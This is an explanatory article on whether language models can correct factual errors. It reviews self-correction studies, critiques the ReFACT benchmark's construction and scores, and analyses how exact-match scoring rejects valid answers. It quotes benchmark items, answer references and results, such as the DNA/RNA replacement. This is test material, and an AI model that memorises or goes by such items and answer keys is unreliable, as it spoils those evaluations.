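# Whether language models can correct their own factual errors, and how exact match and similarity scores measure it

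## What counts as correcting a factual error

A large language model, a program that writes text using patterns learned from a very large body of earlier writing, sometimes makes false statements. Factual error correction is the task of replacing a false statement with a true one. The statement may come from the model's own answer to a question, or from a text that a person or another program wrote. Thorne and Vlachos (2021) introduced the task under that name in *Evidence-based Factual Error Correction*, as an alternative to fact verification, which only judges whether a statement is true or false.

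A factual error is a false statement, whether or not it agrees with a given source text. Agreement with a source is called faithfulness. *ReFACT* (Wang, Preiß and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark, or fixed test set with a scoring rule, made up of altered science answers. It defines faithfulness as consistency with the source, regardless of the truth. A summary that repeats a newspaper's wrong date is therefore faithful but contains a factual error, and correcting the date without saying so would make the summary true but unfaithful. The popular word "hallucination" blurs this distinction. *SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026), for example, uses it both for false content and for content that the available evidence does not support.

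Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text*, sorted 234 correction notices from the Japanese newspaper Nikkei. The error was a wrong word in 121 notices and a wrong number in 79. Another 30 needed a new phrase, and only four concerned grammar. One notice changed "Washington State" to "Oregon State", and another changed "per barrel" to "per gallon". The faulty sentences were grammatical, so a reader could catch the errors only by knowing something about the world.

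### Detection, localization and correction

The sentence "Tokyo hosted the Summer Olympics in 2020" is wrong because the Games were postponed to 2021. Detection means deciding whether the text contains an error. Localization means identifying the wrong words, here "2020", and correction means replacing them with the right ones, here "2021". Someone who vaguely remembers a postponement can detect the error, and probably localize it, without knowing the correct year.

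Localization does not always have a single correct answer. An editor could correct "The Amazon is the longest river in the world" by changing "Amazon" to "Nile" or "the world" to "South America". Huang and Lane list such unclear boundaries among the difficulties of their benchmark, which contains 6,461 machine-written texts in which people have marked the false or unsupported words. They score systems with F1, a number from 0 to 1 that is high only if a system flags most of the errors and little else. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini scored 0.691 when it had to pick out the faulty sentences and 0.498 when it had to pick out the faulty words. Part of the drop occurs because one bad word makes a whole sentence count as faulty, which makes the target larger. But a stronger model, GPT-5.4, also found the word-level task hard, with an F1 of 0.52 on Nikkei articles into which Iwamoto and colleagues had inserted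 newspaper-style errors. They call the task detection, although a system has to mark the words.

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) tested three older models on grade-school mathematics problems and found that models can fix errors they do not detect. Claude 3 Haiku recognized only 15 of its 148 wrong solutions as wrong but repaired 43, while GPT-3.5 recognized 137 of 168 and repaired 45. The likely reason is that a model can solve the problem again and get the right answer without noticing its first mistake. This is much less often possible with facts, because a model cannot calculate something like the year of the Tokyo Games from the question and needs to have learned it.

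Telling a model where the mistake is can help, provided the location is right. When Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (*LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, 2023) gave models the true location, results improved on all five reasoning tasks. Li instead gave each model its own guess at the location. The share of repaired solutions fell from 26.8% to 15.5% for GPT-3.5 and from 29.1% to 12.8% for Claude 3 Haiku. It rose for the third model, DeepSeek, but that result is based on only 30 errors.

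### Removing a falsehood without supplying the fact

A model can remove the false Olympic date without finding the true one, which is harder. It can delete the date ("Tokyo hosted the Summer Olympics"), hedge it ("around 2020") or negate the claim ("Tokyo did not host the Summer Olympics in 2020"). All three sentences are true, but none gives the date of the Games. Negation supplies the correct fact only when there are two possibilities. For example, removing the "not" from "water does not expand when it freezes" fully corrects it. Negating a date, a name or a quantity leaves every other value possible.

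A true replacement can also fail to correct the error. Thorne and Vlachos give the example "France is in South America". Rewriting it as "France is a republic" produces a true sentence, but the correction they want is "France is in Europe". One of their systems turned "Poldark aired on HBO" into "Poldark premiered on TV" because the evidence it retrieved did not name the station. They therefore had people judge separately whether the evidence supported an output and whether the output corrected the claim. For their best system, trained on example corrections and given the right evidence, the evidence supported 88.9% of outputs, and 68.9% corrected the claim. Some of the difference comes from claims that needed no correction.

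How a corrector handles true claims also matters, because its input usually doesn't indicate which statements are false. In *Zero-shot Faithful Factual Error Correction* (2023), the task includes returning a claim unchanged if the evidence already supports it.

An editor who cannot find the correct date may still improve the text by deleting the wrong one. This should count as a retraction rather than a correction, because the text still lacks the correct date.

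### Own errors and planted errors

A model's own error is one it produced when answering, while a planted error is one that somebody deliberately inserted into a correct text. Researchers like planted errors because they can choose the kind and number of errors and use the original wording as the reference answer. Thorne and Vlachos used data in which people had altered facts from Wikipedia, and a system had to undo the alterations. They warned that such alterations may not represent the errors in real documents.

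The types of error differ by source. About a fifth of the Nikkei notices concerned a wrongly converted Japanese character, a number of the wrong magnitude, or a wrong unit or period. Iwamoto and colleagues found only one error of these kinds among 620 false answers from two collections of language-model hallucinations.

A model that can correct planted errors may not be able to correct its own. Planting "2020" in a correct article doesn't change what the model knows, and it may well know that the date is 2021. If the model wrote "2020" itself, it has to correct the error using the same knowledge that produced it.

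Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, tested how well training on planted errors prepares models to correct real ones. They trained small models on worked solutions in which a planted mistake was followed by an admission of the mistake and the correct step. On small Sudoku puzzles, one model then recognized 94% of planted errors but only 8% of the errors made by a copy of the model trained only on correct solutions. In multiplication, the same model corrected 99% of the planted errors and 40% of the real ones. The program that planted the multiplication errors could reproduce more than 95% of the real ones exactly, so unrealistic planted errors do not explain that gap. The models had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), which is tiny by current standards, so the size of the gap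 may differ in large models.

It also matters whose text contains the error. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) planted identical errors in either the user's message or the model's own reply, and models corrected them far more often in the user's message. Tsui calls errors in the user's message "external errors", where "external" refers to the error's location, not to external feedback. When the errors were ones that models had actually made and left uncorrected, moving them to the user's message helped much less, and the models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them. A good score at correcting planted errors in other people's text is therefore weak evidence that a model can correct its own errors.

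### Intrinsic self-correction and external feedback

In intrinsic self-correction, a model revises its own answer with no new information from outside, typically after a prompt to check the answer and fix any mistakes. External feedback is information from outside the model. The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists many sources of it, including search engines, programs that run code, people, stronger models and the answer key.

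Feedback can do part of the correction for the model. If a user replies "that is wrong", the model no longer has to detect the error. If the user adds that the year is the problem, the model doesn't have to locate the error either, and if a search result gives the correct year, the model only has to copy it. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) therefore caution in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* that gains with external feedback do not show that a model can recognize and correct mistakes independently. A model that fails without feedback may still succeed with it.

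Some experiments use the answer key to detect errors without making this obvious, by asking for a revision only when the first answer is wrong. Kamoi and colleagues also exclude experiments in which one model revises another's answer, because these cannot test whether a model can improve its own. They also object to systems that consult a search engine only during revision. The model could have searched before its first answer, so any improvement may be due entirely to the search.

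### Four outcomes and two rates

A revision can turn a wrong answer right, turn a right answer wrong, leave a right answer right or leave a wrong answer wrong. The last outcome includes swapping one wrong answer for another. Two rates summarize the four counts, under names that Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, gave them:

correction rate = (answers that went from wrong to right) ÷ (all answers that were wrong before)

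misjudgment rate = (answers that went from right to wrong) ÷ (all answers that were right before)

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, 60 of them correctly, and then revises everything. It repairs 10 answers and breaks 6.

| | Right after revision | Wrong after revision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before revision | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Wrong before revision | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 64 | 36 | 100 |

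The correction rate is 10 ÷ 40, or 25%, and the misjudgment rate is 6 ÷ 60, or 10%. Accuracy rises only from 60% to 64%. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, who calls the misjudgment rate the corruption rate, states the general relation:

change in accuracy = (share wrong before × correction rate) − (share right before × misjudgment rate)

In the example this gives 0.40 × 0.25 − 0.60 × 0.10 = 0.04. The relation is exact because it only counts answers. It also shows why revision gets riskier as models improve. If a model starts with 60% of its answers right and has a misjudgment rate of 10%, any correction rate above 15% raises its accuracy. If it started at 95%, a correction rate of 25% and a misjudgment rate of 10% would lower its accuracy to 86.75%, and even correcting every wrong answer would not offset the right answers it changed to wrong ones.

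Accuracy before and after revision is not enough to calculate the correction rate and the misjudgment rate. Reitich discusses published results in which GPT-4 had 191 of 200 mathematics answers right before revising them and 183 after. It could have repaired none of its nine wrong answers and broken eight right ones, or repaired all nine and broken seventeen. When researchers publish all four counts, they can show that many answers changed between right and wrong even though accuracy barely changed. Stav and colleagues report that Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy on a set of hard multiple-choice questions went from 35.0% to 34.5%. The model repaired its answers to 12.75% of all the questions and broke its answers to 13.25%, which gives a correction rate of about 20% and a misjudgment rate of about 38%.

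*Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) treats keeping right answers and fixing wrong ones as separate abilities, and reports a trade-off between them when researchers use prompts to steer a model's behavior.

### Who decides what is right

All these counts depend on a rule for deciding which answers are right, and Reitich insists on using the same rule before and after the revision. That rule is hard to choose for factual corrections. Exact match, which accepts only the wording of the reference answer, would pass "2021" and fail "the summer of 2021". It would also fail "1964", although the resulting sentence is true because Tokyo hosted the Games that year too. Thorne and Vlachos ran into this problem because they used single reference sentences, and a valid correction can differ from the reference. Similarity scores allow more variation in wording, but they can also be high for wrong answers.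 Wang and colleagues found that BERTScore, a widely used similarity score, was above 0.85 for science statements that were plausible but wrong. People can judge the content itself, but this is slow and expensive. A second language model can do it quickly, but it makes factual errors of its own. The same batch of revisions can therefore have a high correction rate under one score and a low one under another.

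## Restoring a replaced scientific term: the ReFACT experiment

When a model fails to correct a text, it may have overlooked the error or found it but not known the right words. ReFACT, a benchmark of altered science answers that Wang and colleagues released in September 2025, includes a test that rules out the first cause. The model receives an answer with the error already marked and only has to supply the right term. The best of nine models restored the original term 28% of the time. In the final paper, published in March 2026 at the computational linguistics conference EACL, Wang and colleagues conclude that models lack the necessary knowledge, but the test allows several other explanations.

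### Building the benchmark

ReFACT stands for "Reddit False And Correct Texts". The texts come from r/AskScience, a strictly moderated Reddit forum where users answer science questions and vote on each other's posts. Wang and colleagues took questions with a score of at least 4 and the top-rated answer to each. They kept the 10,282 pairs whose combined length was 500 to 1,000 characters.

Gemma-2-27B, an open model from Google with 27 billion parameters, then planted errors of two kinds. For a negation, it picked out the factual sentences in an answer, wrote a negated version of each, and chose the most convincing one. For an entity replacement, it chose a key term that did not occur in the question, preferably a technical one that laypeople would not know, and replaced every mention it found of the same thing in the answer with something plausible but false. Wang and colleagues used an entailment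 classifier, a second model that judges whether one text follows from another, to discard replacements that were only synonyms of the original term.

One Reddit user asked about the science behind the possibility of immortality. Part of the answer was that when cells replicate, "there's a very small chance that your DNA gets copied over incorrectly". The entity replacement changed "your DNA" to "your RNA". RNA is a related molecule, but cells copy DNA, not RNA, to pass on their genes. A negation of the same sentence reads "there's no chance that your DNA gets copied over incorrectly".

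Three people checked each altered answer. It stayed in the benchmark if at least two of them found that it was coherent, relevant to the question and factually wrong, and that every change was tagged. In the last batch of 400 answers, 58% of the negations and 57% of the replacements passed. The finished benchmark has 1,001 answers, 527 with a negation and 474 with a replaced entity.

Pairs of annotators agreed 72.56% of the time on a sample of 100 answers. This agreement is only moderately good, because two annotators who each accepted 58% of the answers at random would agree on about 51%.

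### Detection and localization

Wang and colleagues tested four of Google's Gemma 3 models, three of Meta's Llama 3 models, and OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. The models could not use a search engine. Each test was separate, so a model that had failed to detect an error was still asked to locate it. The table shows the share of correct responses in each test. In the first two, random guessing would score 0.50. The number before "B" in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

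| Model | Judge one answer | Pick the correct one of two | Locate negated sentence | Locate replaced term | Restore replaced term | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.10 | 0.39 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.19 | 0.49 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.52 |
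| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| GPT-4o | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.54 |

The best detector, Gemma-3-27B, judged 71% of single answers correctly. Models with similar accuracy made different kinds of mistakes. Llama-3.3-70B flagged 90% of the altered answers but, judging from its other scores, also flagged about 55% of the correct ones. GPT-4o-mini flagged only 41% of the altered answers and about 18% of the correct ones. Wang and colleagues also tried SelfCheckGPT, a method that estimates from a model's confidence whether a text is factual. With Gemma-3-27B, its accuracy was 52%, barely better than guessing.

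Most of the larger models located negations more easily than replaced terms. Wang and colleagues suggest that negated claims are easier to catch because of their grammar. For negations, the models also had to find a whole sentence rather than the exact term, and a typical answer of about 130 words has only a handful of sentences.

A response counted as correct if it overlapped enough with the words marked in the benchmark:

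overlap = (characters in both the response and the marked words) ÷ (characters in either)

The overlap had to be at least 0.5. In the DNA example, the marked words are "your RNA", which is eight characters with the space. A model that returned only "RNA" would have an overlap of 3 ÷ 8, or 0.375, and fail despite correctly identifying RNA as the error.

Some models seem to have often given near misses like this, or named the right term along with others. Llama-3.3-70B located 13% of the replaced terms, but its average overlap was 0.24. The successes can contribute at most 0.13 to that average, so the rest must come from responses that had some overlap, but less than 0.5. At least a fifth of the items must have had such a response. GPT-4o-mini located 7% and had an average overlap of 0.20, so for it the same calculation gives at least about a quarter.

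Wang and colleagues nevertheless argue that the models marked entirely the wrong parts of the text. They sorted 5,826 phrases that models had wrongly marked as replaced terms. About 61% were unrelated to the actual error, and 90.6% shared no characters with it. The unrelated phrases included general phrases (35.1% of all wrongly marked phrases), technical terms (12.5%) and named entities (8.8%). Wang and colleagues call these "salient distractors" and think that models pick them because they stand out in the text.

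These are percentages of phrases, not responses. The breakdown covers the seven Gemma and Llama models, which gave 3,318 responses to the 474 items, so they must often have marked several wrong phrases in one response. A model that correctly marked "your RNA" but also marked two harmless terms would add two unrelated phrases to the count. The 61% therefore shows that models flag a lot of text unrelated to the error, not that they missed the error 61% of the time.

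Wang and colleagues also claim that larger models have the same problem, but their evidence that size does not help is weak, at least for Gemma. They compare the smallest Gemma model (1 billion parameters), with an unrelated share of 67%, to the largest Llama model (70 billion), with 61%. From the smallest to the largest Gemma model, the unrelated share falls from 67.3% to 51.8%, and the share of replaced terms the models located rises from 10% to 46%. Among the Llama models, the unrelated share falls only from about 64% to 61%.

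The Gemma models may also have had an advantage. An older Gemma model inserted the errors, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a model may detect its own false statements more easily than other models do. If this extends to related models, it could help explain why Gemma-3-12B located 46% of the replaced terms and the much larger Llama-3.3-70B only 13%. Wang and colleagues themselves suggest that better training data or a more efficient design may explain the gap.

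### Restoring the original term

In the correction test, the model had to return the term that the planted error had replaced. Wang and colleagues describe the input as the altered answer with the wrong term marked. However, the prompt in their appendix asks for replacements for "mask" tags, and a mask normally hides the words it covers. If the wrong term was hidden, the model had to complete "there's a very small chance that ___ gets copied over incorrectly" without seeing "your RNA". A model can fill in this blank without recognizing any error. The task might also be harder than correcting a visible error, because "RNA" is a strong hint that the correct term is "DNA".

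In both cases the model was given the position of the new term, so the low scores cannot be due to failure to find the error. GPT-4o restored 28% of the terms, or about 133 of 474. Gemma-3-27B restored 24% and Llama-3.3-70B 16%, while the two smallest models restored almost none. With 474 items, the margin of error for the best scores is about four percentage points, so GPT-4o may not be better than Gemma-3-27B. Both clearly did better than Llama-3.3-70B.

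In Wang and colleagues' table, Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o-mini did worse at locating replaced terms than at restoring them, which contradicts the paper's claim that correction was the hardest task for every model. GPT-4o-mini restored 21% and located 7%, although the strict overlap rule probably accounts for some of the difference.

The test leaves out negations because models reversed them almost perfectly in preliminary experiments. They are easy to correct, since the model only has to remove the negation. GPT-4o's score of 28% therefore covers only errors that require a new term, which makes it much lower than a score on the whole benchmark would be. If GPT-4o had also restored every negation, it would have scored about 66%.

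A model working on its own would first have to find the wrong term. GPT-4o located 47% of the replaced terms and restored 28%. ReFACT does not measure how often a model does both, but if the two were independent, GPT-4o would do both for about 13% of the items.

### Two sets of correction scores

The correction scores in the paper's text differ from those in its table. In the first version, Wang and colleagues write that GPT-4o scored 0.47, Gemma-3-27B 0.44 and Llama-3.3-70B 0.23, but the table lists 0.28, 0.24 and 0.16. For the conference version, they changed only GPT-4o's score in the text, to 0.28. The text now describes GPT-4o as the best model with 0.28, but the next sentence gives Gemma-3-27B a score of 0.44.

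The averages in the table help to decide which scores to use. For GPT-4o, the average of the five tests is

(0.67 + 0.60 + 0.66 + 0.47 + 0.28) ÷ 5 = 0.536,

which rounds to the 0.54 in the table. With a correction score of 0.47 the average would be 0.57. For Gemma-3-27B, the table's 0.24 gives the printed average of 0.52, while 0.44 would give 0.56. The averages of the other seven models also fit their correction scores in the table.

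This shows that Wang and colleagues calculated the averages from the scores in the table, but not that those scores are right. Wang and colleagues also list 0.28, 0.24 and 0.16 on the project's code page, so these are the better figures to cite. The higher figures may be left over from an earlier run, but the paper does not explain them.

### Whether the models lacked the knowledge

Wang and colleagues write that models "cannot 'reason' their way out of a knowledge deficit", based on an experiment in which prompts that added worked examples and step-by-step reasoning usually did not help. Gemma-3-27B's score fell from 0.71 to 0.64, and Llama-3.3-70B's hardly changed. But the experiment tested whether models could detect errors, not whether they could correct them. The original prompt also already told models to analyze the answer "step by step", so the experiment did not compare reasoning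 with no reasoning.

Other results fit their explanation better. The Gemma models' correction scores rise with size, from 0.00 to 0.10, 0.19 and 0.24, as expected if larger models remember more science. GPT-4o also picked the correct answer only 60% of the time when it saw both versions, even though that test did not require it to reproduce specific wording.

Still, the DNA example requires only school biology, and GPT-4o can certainly state that cells copy their DNA. Turning each gap into a question, such as "Which molecule do cells copy before they divide?", would test directly for missing knowledge. If a model answered correctly but failed to fill the gap, missing knowledge would not explain the failure. Wang and colleagues report no such test. They also did not ask scientists to fill the gaps, so an expert's score is unknown.

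The scoring rule is one reason an expert might score well below 100%. Wang and colleagues used exact match, ignoring only differences in spacing. In their example, the reference answer is "your DNA". A model that filled the gap with "DNA" would score zero, even though the resulting sentence would be true and grammatical.

Many gaps also have more than one correct answer. The question in one item on the code page is why there are no saltwater amphibians, and the answer describes how the crab-eating frog can "retain osmotic equilibrium with a saltwater environment". Gemma-2-27B had changed "osmotic equilibrium" to "osmotic disequilibrium". "Osmotic balance" would also correct the error but does not match the reference answer. One of the examples in the prompt for planting errors has the same problem. In it, "contaminated surfaces" replaces "the air" as the most common route of COVID-19 transmission,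 and a model could reasonably answer "airborne droplets". If the mask hid the wrong term, even more answers would be acceptable, because the model could not see what kind of statement it was supposed to fix.

Repeated terms make correction harder, because a model that has to match every mention has more chances to fail. According to Wang and colleagues, 16.5% of the 1,001 answers have several marked places because the replaced term occurred more than once. If all of these roughly 165 answers are entity replacements, they make up about a third of the correction test. The mentions can also differ in form. For example, a text may use both an institute's full name and its abbreviation.

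The Reddit answers may themselves contain errors, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Votes partly reflect popularity, and the annotators' main task was to check that the altered answer was wrong, not that the rest of it was right. These checks may also have been fairly light. The instructions on an unsigned web page titled *New Annotation Guidelines* are to check facts with one Google search and to use ChatGPT to explain unfamiliar terms. The page does not name ReFACT, but it describes the same annotation software and the same kind of swapped entities. If it was written for the project, Wang and colleagues are generous in calling the benchmark "expert-annotated".

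Errors in the original Reddit answers would probably distort detection and localization more than correction. If a model noticed a real mistake elsewhere in an answer, its response would count as a false alarm. Only the replaced term matters in the correction test. The original term is more likely to be right than the rest of the answer, because an annotator who rejected "your RNA" as false must have had some idea of what was true.

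Strict scoring and the existence of other terms that fit the sentence are therefore more serious alternatives to missing knowledge as explanations for the low scores. Wrong answers rarely pass exact match here, so GPT-4o's 28% is best read as the minimum share of acceptable corrections. The real share could be somewhat or much higher. Having people grade even a sample of the rejected answers would have given a better estimate.

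### Planted errors and older models

All the errors in ReFACT were planted in text that people wrote, so the scores do not measure how well the models repair their own errors. The replacements do resemble one common type of model error. In a Japanese collection of false model answers, Iwamoto and colleagues found many that confused one named entity with another of the same type, such as one former prime minister with another. But the instructions to Gemma-2-27B also encouraged less natural replacements, with examples such as turning "mirror neurons" into "echo neurons" and "driplines", a term from nuclear physics, into "stabilitylines". A model that knows the field might reject such invented terms because it has never seen them, but it could not use that clue when one real term replaces another.

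The nine models date from 2024 and early 2025, and much stronger ones have since replaced them. No ReFACT scores appear to have been published for newer models, so it is unknown how far the 28% has risen. The closest recent results are for detecting errors. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) reports a test with 100 errors planted in ten research papers. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 caught 71 of them, and all the general-purpose models together caught 91. Research papers differ a lot from short Reddit answers, and the test did not ask models to correct the errors.

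## Exact match: what it accepts and what it rejects

GPT-4o's score of 28% in ReFACT's correction test is the share of replaced terms that it restored word for word. The rule behind the figure is exact match, which compares two strings of characters. For one item with one reference answer, it is

exact match = 1 if n(output) = n(reference), and 0 otherwise

Here n is a normalization, a fixed set of changes a program makes to both strings before comparing them. The test's score is the average of its items' scores.

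### Normalization

Wang and colleagues normalize only whitespace, so an answer with an extra space still matches, but one with different capitalization does not. Question-answering evaluations usually normalize more, following SQuAD, a large collection of questions about Wikipedia passages. Sekharan, Umapathy and Phadke (2026), in *SAGE-QA*, describe the standard steps: converting everything to lower case, then removing punctuation, articles and extra spaces.

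The table shows four rules applied to the ReFACT item about the crab-eating frog, whose reference answer is "osmotic equilibrium". The last rule accepts any output that contains the reference answer, regardless of case.

| Output | Whitespace only | Case ignored too | Punctuation and articles ignored too | Reference appears in output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| osmotic equilibrium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
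| Osmotic equilibrium | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| the osmotic equilibrium. | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| osmotic equilibrium or osmotic stress | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| osmotic balance | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| osmotic disequilibrium | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Normalization can also erase differences that matter, especially in science. Ignoring case makes "Co" (cobalt) equal to "CO" (carbon monoxide). Removing punctuation turns "1.4" into "14", and removing articles turns "hepatitis A" into "hepatitis". Normalization also leaves many harmless differences in place. Under the SQuAD rules, "DNA" doesn't match "your DNA", because "your" is not an article.

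The rule in the last column suits models that answer in full sentences. Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, chose it because "Italian." and "Italian is the official language of Italy." are both correct answers to a question about Italy's official language. When they checked a sample by hand, the rule was right in more than 95% of cases in English and more than 88% in four other languages. But a model can pass by naming several candidates, as in the fourth row. It can even pass with the opposite of the right answer, as "disequilibrium" would if the reference were just "equilibrium".

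Some researchers also call this looser rule "exact match", as *A corrective agentic hybrid RAG and an operations-grounded evaluation* (2026) does when evaluating a question-answering system for a scientific facility. Two exact-match scores are therefore comparable only if they were computed with the same rule.

### One reference answer or several

A benchmark can list several reference answers for one question, and an output then scores 1 if it matches any of them. ReFACT has only one reference for each replaced term.

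Lists of accepted answers work well for names, because someone can write down most of the common variants in advance. *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the footballer Lionel Messi, whom a model might also call "Messi", "Leo Messi" or "Lionel Andrés Messi".

This is much harder for descriptions. Sekharan and colleagues discuss a SQuAD question whose three reference answers are cut from the same sentence. The shortest is "round trip through all sites in Milan", and the other two add a few words at the start or end. "Finding a round trip of at most 10 km visiting every site in Milan" means the same as the longest but scores zero on exact match.

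Even people do not reach 100% under these rules. The human score on the SQuAD 2.0 leaderboard is 86.8%, although the people could read the passage and the benchmark accepts several answers.

Models can learn the wording that a benchmark expects. Sekharan and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model from 2024, on 87,000 SQuAD examples. On new questions that the passage could answer, its share of exact matches rose from 65% to 94%. Claude Opus 4.6, a far stronger model that they did not train, reached only 79%. But a judge model that was given the passage and not the reference answers accepted 95% of the Opus answers that failed exact match. So the small model's lead probably comes more from learning how the annotators phrase answers than from better reading.

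### Guessing and near misses

Guessing scores about 50% in detection but close to 0% when a model has to produce a missing term, because there are thousands of terms to choose from.

This makes the drop from detection to correction look larger than it is. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share k of the detection items and flips a coin for the rest. Then

accuracy = k + (1 − k) ÷ 2, so k = 2 × accuracy − 1

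GPT-4o's detection accuracy of 0.67 gives k = 0.34, which is not far above its correction score of 0.28. The gap is wider for Gemma-3-27B, with k at 0.42 and a correction score of 0.24. These comparisons are rough, because models do not guess purely at random and the detection test also includes negations. Still, correct guesses in detection could explain most of GPT-4o's apparent drop from detection to correction.

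Exact match also gives no credit for close answers. "Osmotic equilibria", "osmotic pressure" and "photosynthesis" would all score zero, although the first is wrong only because it is plural and the last has nothing to do with the sentence.

### The argument for exact match

The case for using exact match to grade corrections rests on three premises:

1. A correction must name the right fact.
2. The reference answer names that fact.
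3. No other string names it.

If all three are true, an output is a correction if and only if it matches the reference.

The first premise follows from the difference between correcting a falsehood and merely removing it or swapping it for an unrelated truth.

The second premise depends on the quality of the data. Wang, Cheng and colleagues found factual errors in the reference answers of two widely used question collections, Natural Questions and TriviaQA. They kept some of these answers and graded against them, so a model could lose points for a correct answer. In ReFACT the premise is more likely to hold, since annotators had to recognize the replacement as false.

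The third premise is the weakest. Exact match gives a model zero for changing "osmotic disequilibrium" to "osmotic balance", but this should count as a correction. The frog sentence continues "with a saltwater environment", so "balance" can only refer to the relation between the frog and the water, and here it means the same as "equilibrium". A strict biologist could defend the zero because the two terms can differ in other contexts: a sea fish keeps its body fluids much less salty than the water around it, so one might say that it maintains its osmotic balance even though it is not in osmotic equilibrium with the sea.

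ReFACT's construction conflicts with the third premise. Wang and colleagues discarded synonyms when they planted the errors, so they accepted that a different string can state the same fact. But they made no such allowance when they graded the models' corrections. They chose exact match, even though it rejects some right answers, because a similarity score had rated wrong answers too highly.

*PoTRE* (2026), which tests a method for improving models' reasoning, lists correct answers that exact match rejected. Some differed from the reference only in form, such as "7/5" for "1.4" or "Option I" for "I". A harder case to decide is "Aspergillosis", where the reference was "Fungal infection". Aspergillosis is a fungal infection, so the answer implies the reference and adds detail. If the reference were "Aspergillosis", the answer "Fungal infection" would not be acceptable, because it doesn't show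 knowledge of which infection it is.

Without the third premise, a mismatch no longer shows that the model was wrong, though a match remains good evidence of a correction. Exact match could still rank models correctly if it rejected the same share of each model's correct answers, although every score would be too low.

### How many correct answers exact match misses

The largest recent test of this is *CulturalRiddles* (Nguyen, Hu and colleagues, October 2026), a benchmark of 6,191 original riddles in 51 languages. The writers aimed for riddles with a single exact answer, typically of one to four words. In one German riddle, the solver must give the "name of the German 9/11". Germans write the day before the month, so this means 9 November, the date of several turning points in German history. The reference answer is "Schicksalstag", or "day of fate".

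Nguyen and colleagues tested 28 model configurations. They first accepted every answer that matched the reference, ignoring capitalization. Native speakers then graded the most frequent of the remaining answers. They accepted "Schicksalstag der Deutschen" ("the Germans' day of fate") but rejected "9. November" because it gives the date instead of its name. Two language models graded most of the rest, and their verdict counted only if they agreed.

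Exact match missed about 47% of the answers that this process finally judged correct. Without the language models' verdicts, the figure is still 43%, because native speakers accepted 21,357 answers in addition to the 28,049 exact matches. Better normalization would have recovered some of the missed answers. However, the native speakers marked 8,187 as valid answers that differed from the reference, such as another accepted name for the same game, and simple text cleaning would not catch those.

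The share of correct answers that exact match missed varied by model. The review raised accuracy by 64% to 166% relative to the exact-match score, excluding the smallest model, which gained even more. Exact match had therefore missed 39% to 62% of these models' correct answers (r ÷ (1 + r), where r is the relative rise). Weaker models generally gained more in relative terms, and the ranking changed. Claude Opus 4.7 with extended reasoning moved from fifth place to third. This undermines the claim that exact match at least ranks models correctly.

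Exact match misses far fewer correct answers when models answer from a passage, because they can copy its wording. Sekharan and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna as a judge to grade answers from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro that did not match any reference. When an answer had to mean the same as a reference, the judge accepted 35.5% of Opus's non-matching answers and 41.2% of Gemini's. When the passage had to support the answer, it accepted 95.3% of Opus's and 94.0% of Gemini's. If these accepted answers count as correct along with the exact matches, exact match misses about 6% to 18% of correct answers, depending on the model and the standard. Sekharan and colleagues did not have people check the judge's verdicts, which may be wrong.

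They also report that Gemini led Opus by 86.7 to 85.2 in exact match, but Opus led by 92.8 to 91.7 when the judge compared meanings. This reversal depends on partial credit. The judge gave 493 of Opus's answers between 0.80 and 0.94 points for partly agreeing with a reference. If only answers scoring at least 0.95 count, Gemini stays ahead, by 89.1% to 88.4%.

### What this means for the 28%

If exact match accepts no wrong answers, the true share of correct answers is

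true share = exact-match score ÷ (1 − share of correct answers missed)

If exact match missed acceptable terms on ReFACT at the same rate as on the riddles, GPT-4o's score would become 0.28 ÷ (1 − 0.47), or about 0.53, meaning that it corrected more than half of the replaced terms. About 117 of the 341 terms that exact match rejected would then have to be acceptable.

The calculation shows how much the scoring rule could matter, but it is not an estimate. The riddle answers were in 51 languages, many of them with several spellings for the same name, whereas ReFACT is in English. But ReFACT's rule is stricter because it also rejects differences in capital letters. The miss rate also varies between models, and Nguyen and colleagues did not test GPT-4o. Their miss rates of 39% to 62% would give results from 0.46 to 0.74, while the SQuAD rates of 6% to 18% would give only 0.30 to 0.34.

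A single experiment can give very different estimates, depending on which of its rates one applies to GPT-4o. In the stricter of the two SQuAD gradings, the judge accepted 35.5% of Opus's non-matching answers. If the same share of GPT-4o's rejected terms were acceptable, its score would be 0.28 + 0.72 × 0.355, or about 0.54. But those accepted answers made up only 7% of all the answers Opus got right, because most of its answers had matched a reference. If exact match also missed 7% of GPT-4o's correct terms, its score would rise only to 0.30.

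### Planted errors and natural errors

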